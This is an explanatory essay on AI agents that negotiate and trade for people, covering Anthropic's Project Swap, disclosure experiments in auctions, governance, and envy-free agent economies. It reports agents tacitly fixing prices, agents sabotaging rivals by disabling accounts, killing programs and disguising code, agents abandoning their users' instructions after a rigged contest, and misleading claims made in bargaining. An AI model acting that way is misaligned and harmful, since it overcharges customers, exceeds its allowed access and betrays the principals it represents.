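In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea under tighter control. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then went onto an open trading floor to find each employee a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent predicted their taste. The agent put 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as the participant did. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though guessing would give 50 per cent.

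If two agents swap books, and each has only a 61 per cent chance of being right that its principal will prefer the new one, both people are better off in 37 per cent of swaps, only one in 48 per cent, and neither in 15 per cent. Real agents should do better if they trade only when the preference seems clear. Still, these figures are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. The methods in the previous section help an agent estimate what the other side wants, but in this market an agent might have gained more from another five minutes with its own principal.

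Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal because Anthropic varied the instructions itself this time.

Instructions may still matter. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better outcomes against other agents in an international competition. Both results can be true, because telling an agent to be aggressive may achieve nothing while making it friendlier helps.

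In December 2026, Yale University announced a larger comparison of five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university promised "some of the clearest answers yet" about which model wins and why, but it did not name the models or the winner in its announcement. The comparison therefore adds nothing yet to Anthropic's estimates of how much a better model is worth.

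### When everyone knows everyone's limits

One agent in Project Deal that was looking for a bike said in its listing that it had up to 100 dollars to spend. The seller's agent asked for 75, and they settled on 65. A human buyer would usually keep that limit secret, but openness may help, since two parties who hide their limits may miss a deal that would suit both.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how much agents should know about each other. They used ten models, told the agents to maximise their own gains, and in the main tests had each model trade with copies of itself. One of their markets was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each wanting to trade one unit. It worked as follows:

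1. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time, with no chance to revise them.
2. The auction ranks the bids from the highest down and the asking prices from the lowest up, and pairs them in that order.
3. A pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The price is halfway between the two.

Under "coarse" disclosure, agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked, but not the others' values or costs. Under full disclosure, they knew every value and cost. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gains that five of the models achieved over 30 markets.

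| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would have achieved more than 99 per cent of the possible gains. The problem was the prices, because with full disclosure sellers set their asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine.

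Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and it costs the seller 20. If neither knows the other's figure, a low bid or a high asking price could easily lose the deal, so the buyer might bid 85 and the seller ask for 35. They trade at 60 and gain 40 each. If both figures are public, the buyer knows that the seller could accept much less and bids 45, while the seller knows that the buyer could pay much more and asks for 75. They do not trade, so they lose a combined gain of 80.

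If both agents had named 60, neither could have done better by changing its price, and the same is true of 45 or 75. With full disclosure, the agents know how much there is to share but not how to share it, so they are in much the same position as the two players in the previous section who each demanded part of ten crowns.

This also explains why the harm from full disclosure depended on the margin between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. When every worthwhile trade had a wide margin, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with full disclosure, and the tenth completed the same number. When the smallest margin was narrow, several models completed more. If an item is worth 52 to the buyer and costs the seller 50, they have little to bargain over, and if both know these figures, they know the price has to be between 50 and 52.

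A market that gives agents only one chance to name a price probably exaggerates the problem. Erdogan and colleagues also let a buyer and a seller exchange offers over two, four or six messages, the last of which could only accept or refuse. They scored each agreement by

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. An even split scores 1, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. With full disclosure, the average score of Opus 5.5's agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

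When a negotiation is limited to two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. A first mover that knows the other's limit can then ask for nearly all of the gain. When GPT-5.1's sellers moved first and knew only that a worthwhile deal existed, they took an average of 68.8 per cent of the gain in the deals they made. When they knew the buyer's exact value, they took 97.3 per cent. With six messages and the same knowledge, their share fell to 74.5 per cent, while Grok 4.7's sellers still took 98.7 per cent.

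Disclosure helped when good deals were hard to find. In another test, two agents traded quantities of different goods, and each knew at least how the other ranked them. With ten kinds of goods, also knowing the other's exact values raised total gains for nine models. With only two kinds, the effect depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent, partly because its agents made more counteroffers that gave themselves a larger share of a smaller total.

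A market can also give the exact figures to a mediator that looks for the deal with the largest total gain, and let each side accept or refuse it. In the experiment, this came close to the best possible result, but the mediator had the true figures, and real traders would have a reason to misreport theirs. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews trading rules from the trading floor to AI agents and concludes that such obstacles never disappear and only their cost shifts.

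The fall of 30 percentage points for Opus 5.5 is a rough estimate, because Erdogan and colleagues selected the markets for particular features and their error margins do not include how much a model's answers vary when it sees the same market twice. The direction of the change is more certain, because all six pairings of four different models also did worse in the auction with full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

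### Agents that cooperate too well

In those auctions, buyers and sellers lost money because they could not settle on a price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game from August 2026 in which sellers' agents had no trouble settling on a price with each other. Between three and eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If customers always choose the cheapest seller, the price should fall almost to the wholesale price.

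When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Keeping prices high is tempting because it can earn a seller more than undercutting its rivals. Suppose four sellers buy at 10 and sell to 100 customers per round. If they all charge 15, each sells to 25 customers and earns 125 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and earns 499 that round, but if the others then cut their prices too, it earns almost nothing afterwards. Keeping to 15 earns 500 over four rounds, so an agent that expects to be in the market at least that long earns more by not undercutting.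 The customers together pay 500 more per round than they would at the wholesale price.

Anthropic does not report how far above the wholesale price its agents settled, so the experiment does not show how much customers would lose. The agents also all ran on Claude models, which often make the same choices. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name. Agents from different companies might find it harder to match prices without talking. Similarity can also hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all betrayed one another at the same moment and lowered their own rewards.

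Price coordination is harder to police when sellers' agents do it without a private channel. Competition law generally forbids sellers to agree on prices, but a seller that only watches its rivals' public prices and matches them has made no agreement. A marketplace could hide rivals' prices from sellers, but customers need to see them, and a seller's agent can pose as a customer.

In another test in the same series, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as someone else's.

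Runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, usually ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had locked the others out first. Many of the agents that made peace apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the others accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. If the three users are colleagues, this may be the best outcome. If they are competitors, two of the agents have given away their users' interests in a deal that none of the users approved.

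Agents need much the same skill to end the sabotage as to fix prices. In both cases, they work out what the others want and find an arrangement that each of them will keep. But in the pricing game, customers paid for the deal without having a say in it, and a camera buyer would see only that every seller asks for 230 euros. A test that measured only how well agents get on with each other would give the price-fixers an excellent score.

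### What an agent owes the other side

An agent that works for one party may still have duties to the other. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. Lawyers are a natural model because they represent one side but must follow rules about how they treat the other.

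The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side. A statement about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily does not count as one of material fact. By that standard, a seller's agent could say "I cannot go below 80" when it would accept 60, but could not say that a scratched lens was flawless.

Many claims fall between these two. In one exchange that Erdogan and colleagues recorded, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gain from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent objected and got a more even deal. A weaker agent might have accepted the claim, so people need such a duty most when their agents are least able to detect a breach.

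A duty to the other side also costs the principal money. An Opus seller that bargained less hard with a Haiku buyer would give up the few dollars that made Opus worth choosing. If only one company restrained its agents this way, principals who wanted the best price would go to a competitor, so the duty would work better as a market rule that binds every agent than as one company's policy.

An agent also can't easily tell when it is overpowering the other side. A buyer that accepts the first price may have a weak model, but it may also be in a hurry or think the price is a bargain. Even the participants in Project Deal, who knew what their own goods were worth to them, did not seem to notice when a weaker model had got them worse deals.

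Consideration for the other side can do harm if the other side is a competitor, as when agents accommodate each other by fixing prices. Agents with a rule against crushing a counterparty would also need a rule against making deals at the expense of outsiders, and they would have to recognise which one applied.

Lawyers who break their profession's rules can lose their licence, but agents, as Anthropic puts it, enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. The reputation systems described earlier could provide part of this accountability, but they would not settle who writes the rules. If one company's models represented both buyer and seller, that company would be setting the duties of both.

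In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in existing markets. The paper also asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. For example, someone who overpaid because agents matched prices would struggle to say which agent to complain about.

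### Equal budgets and bounded markets

Another approach is to change the market instead of the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, addresses the problem that people will have agents of unequal ability. It suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents can spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by an "envy test". The auction passes if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

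Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and each values a leftover credit at 1. Ana values an hour of computing at 80 and a dataset at 40. Ben values the hour at 50 and the dataset at 70. If their agents bid up to these values, Ana gets the hour for 51 credits and Ben gets the dataset for 41. Each ends up with a total value of 129 and would get only 99 from the other's purchase and leftover credits, so neither envies the other.

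Now suppose Ben has a weaker agent that stops bidding for the dataset at 30. Ana buys the hour for 51 and the dataset for 31, and ends up with 138. Ben keeps 100 unspent credits but would have got 138 from Ana's position. The auction fails the envy test even though both started with the same budget. The proposal acknowledges this risk, and Project Deal suggests it is real. Every participant there had 100 dollars to spend, but those with the weaker model got worse prices.

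The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to bid for them, so their preferences would have to count in some other way. The form of the auction matters too, because agents that knew one another's values and had only one chance to name a price might overreach, as they did in the double auctions with full disclosure.

The same researchers would also put a boundary around the agents' market, which they call a "sandbox economy". The special currency would help because people could supervise the points where agents exchange it for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then be less likely to spread. As a warning, the researchers cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse of share prices that automated trading programs are thought to have caused.

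A fully sealed market would be useless, because a camera bought there has to arrive at a real address and the seller wants real money. Every opening that makes the market useful also lets some trouble through. No single company or government controls how open the boundary is. A firm that lets its agents trade freely outside may win customers from firms that don't, so the boundary holds only if most firms agree to keep it.

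A boundary would also not protect the customers inside it, because the camera buyer still overpays if the sellers' agents match their prices in credits instead of euros.
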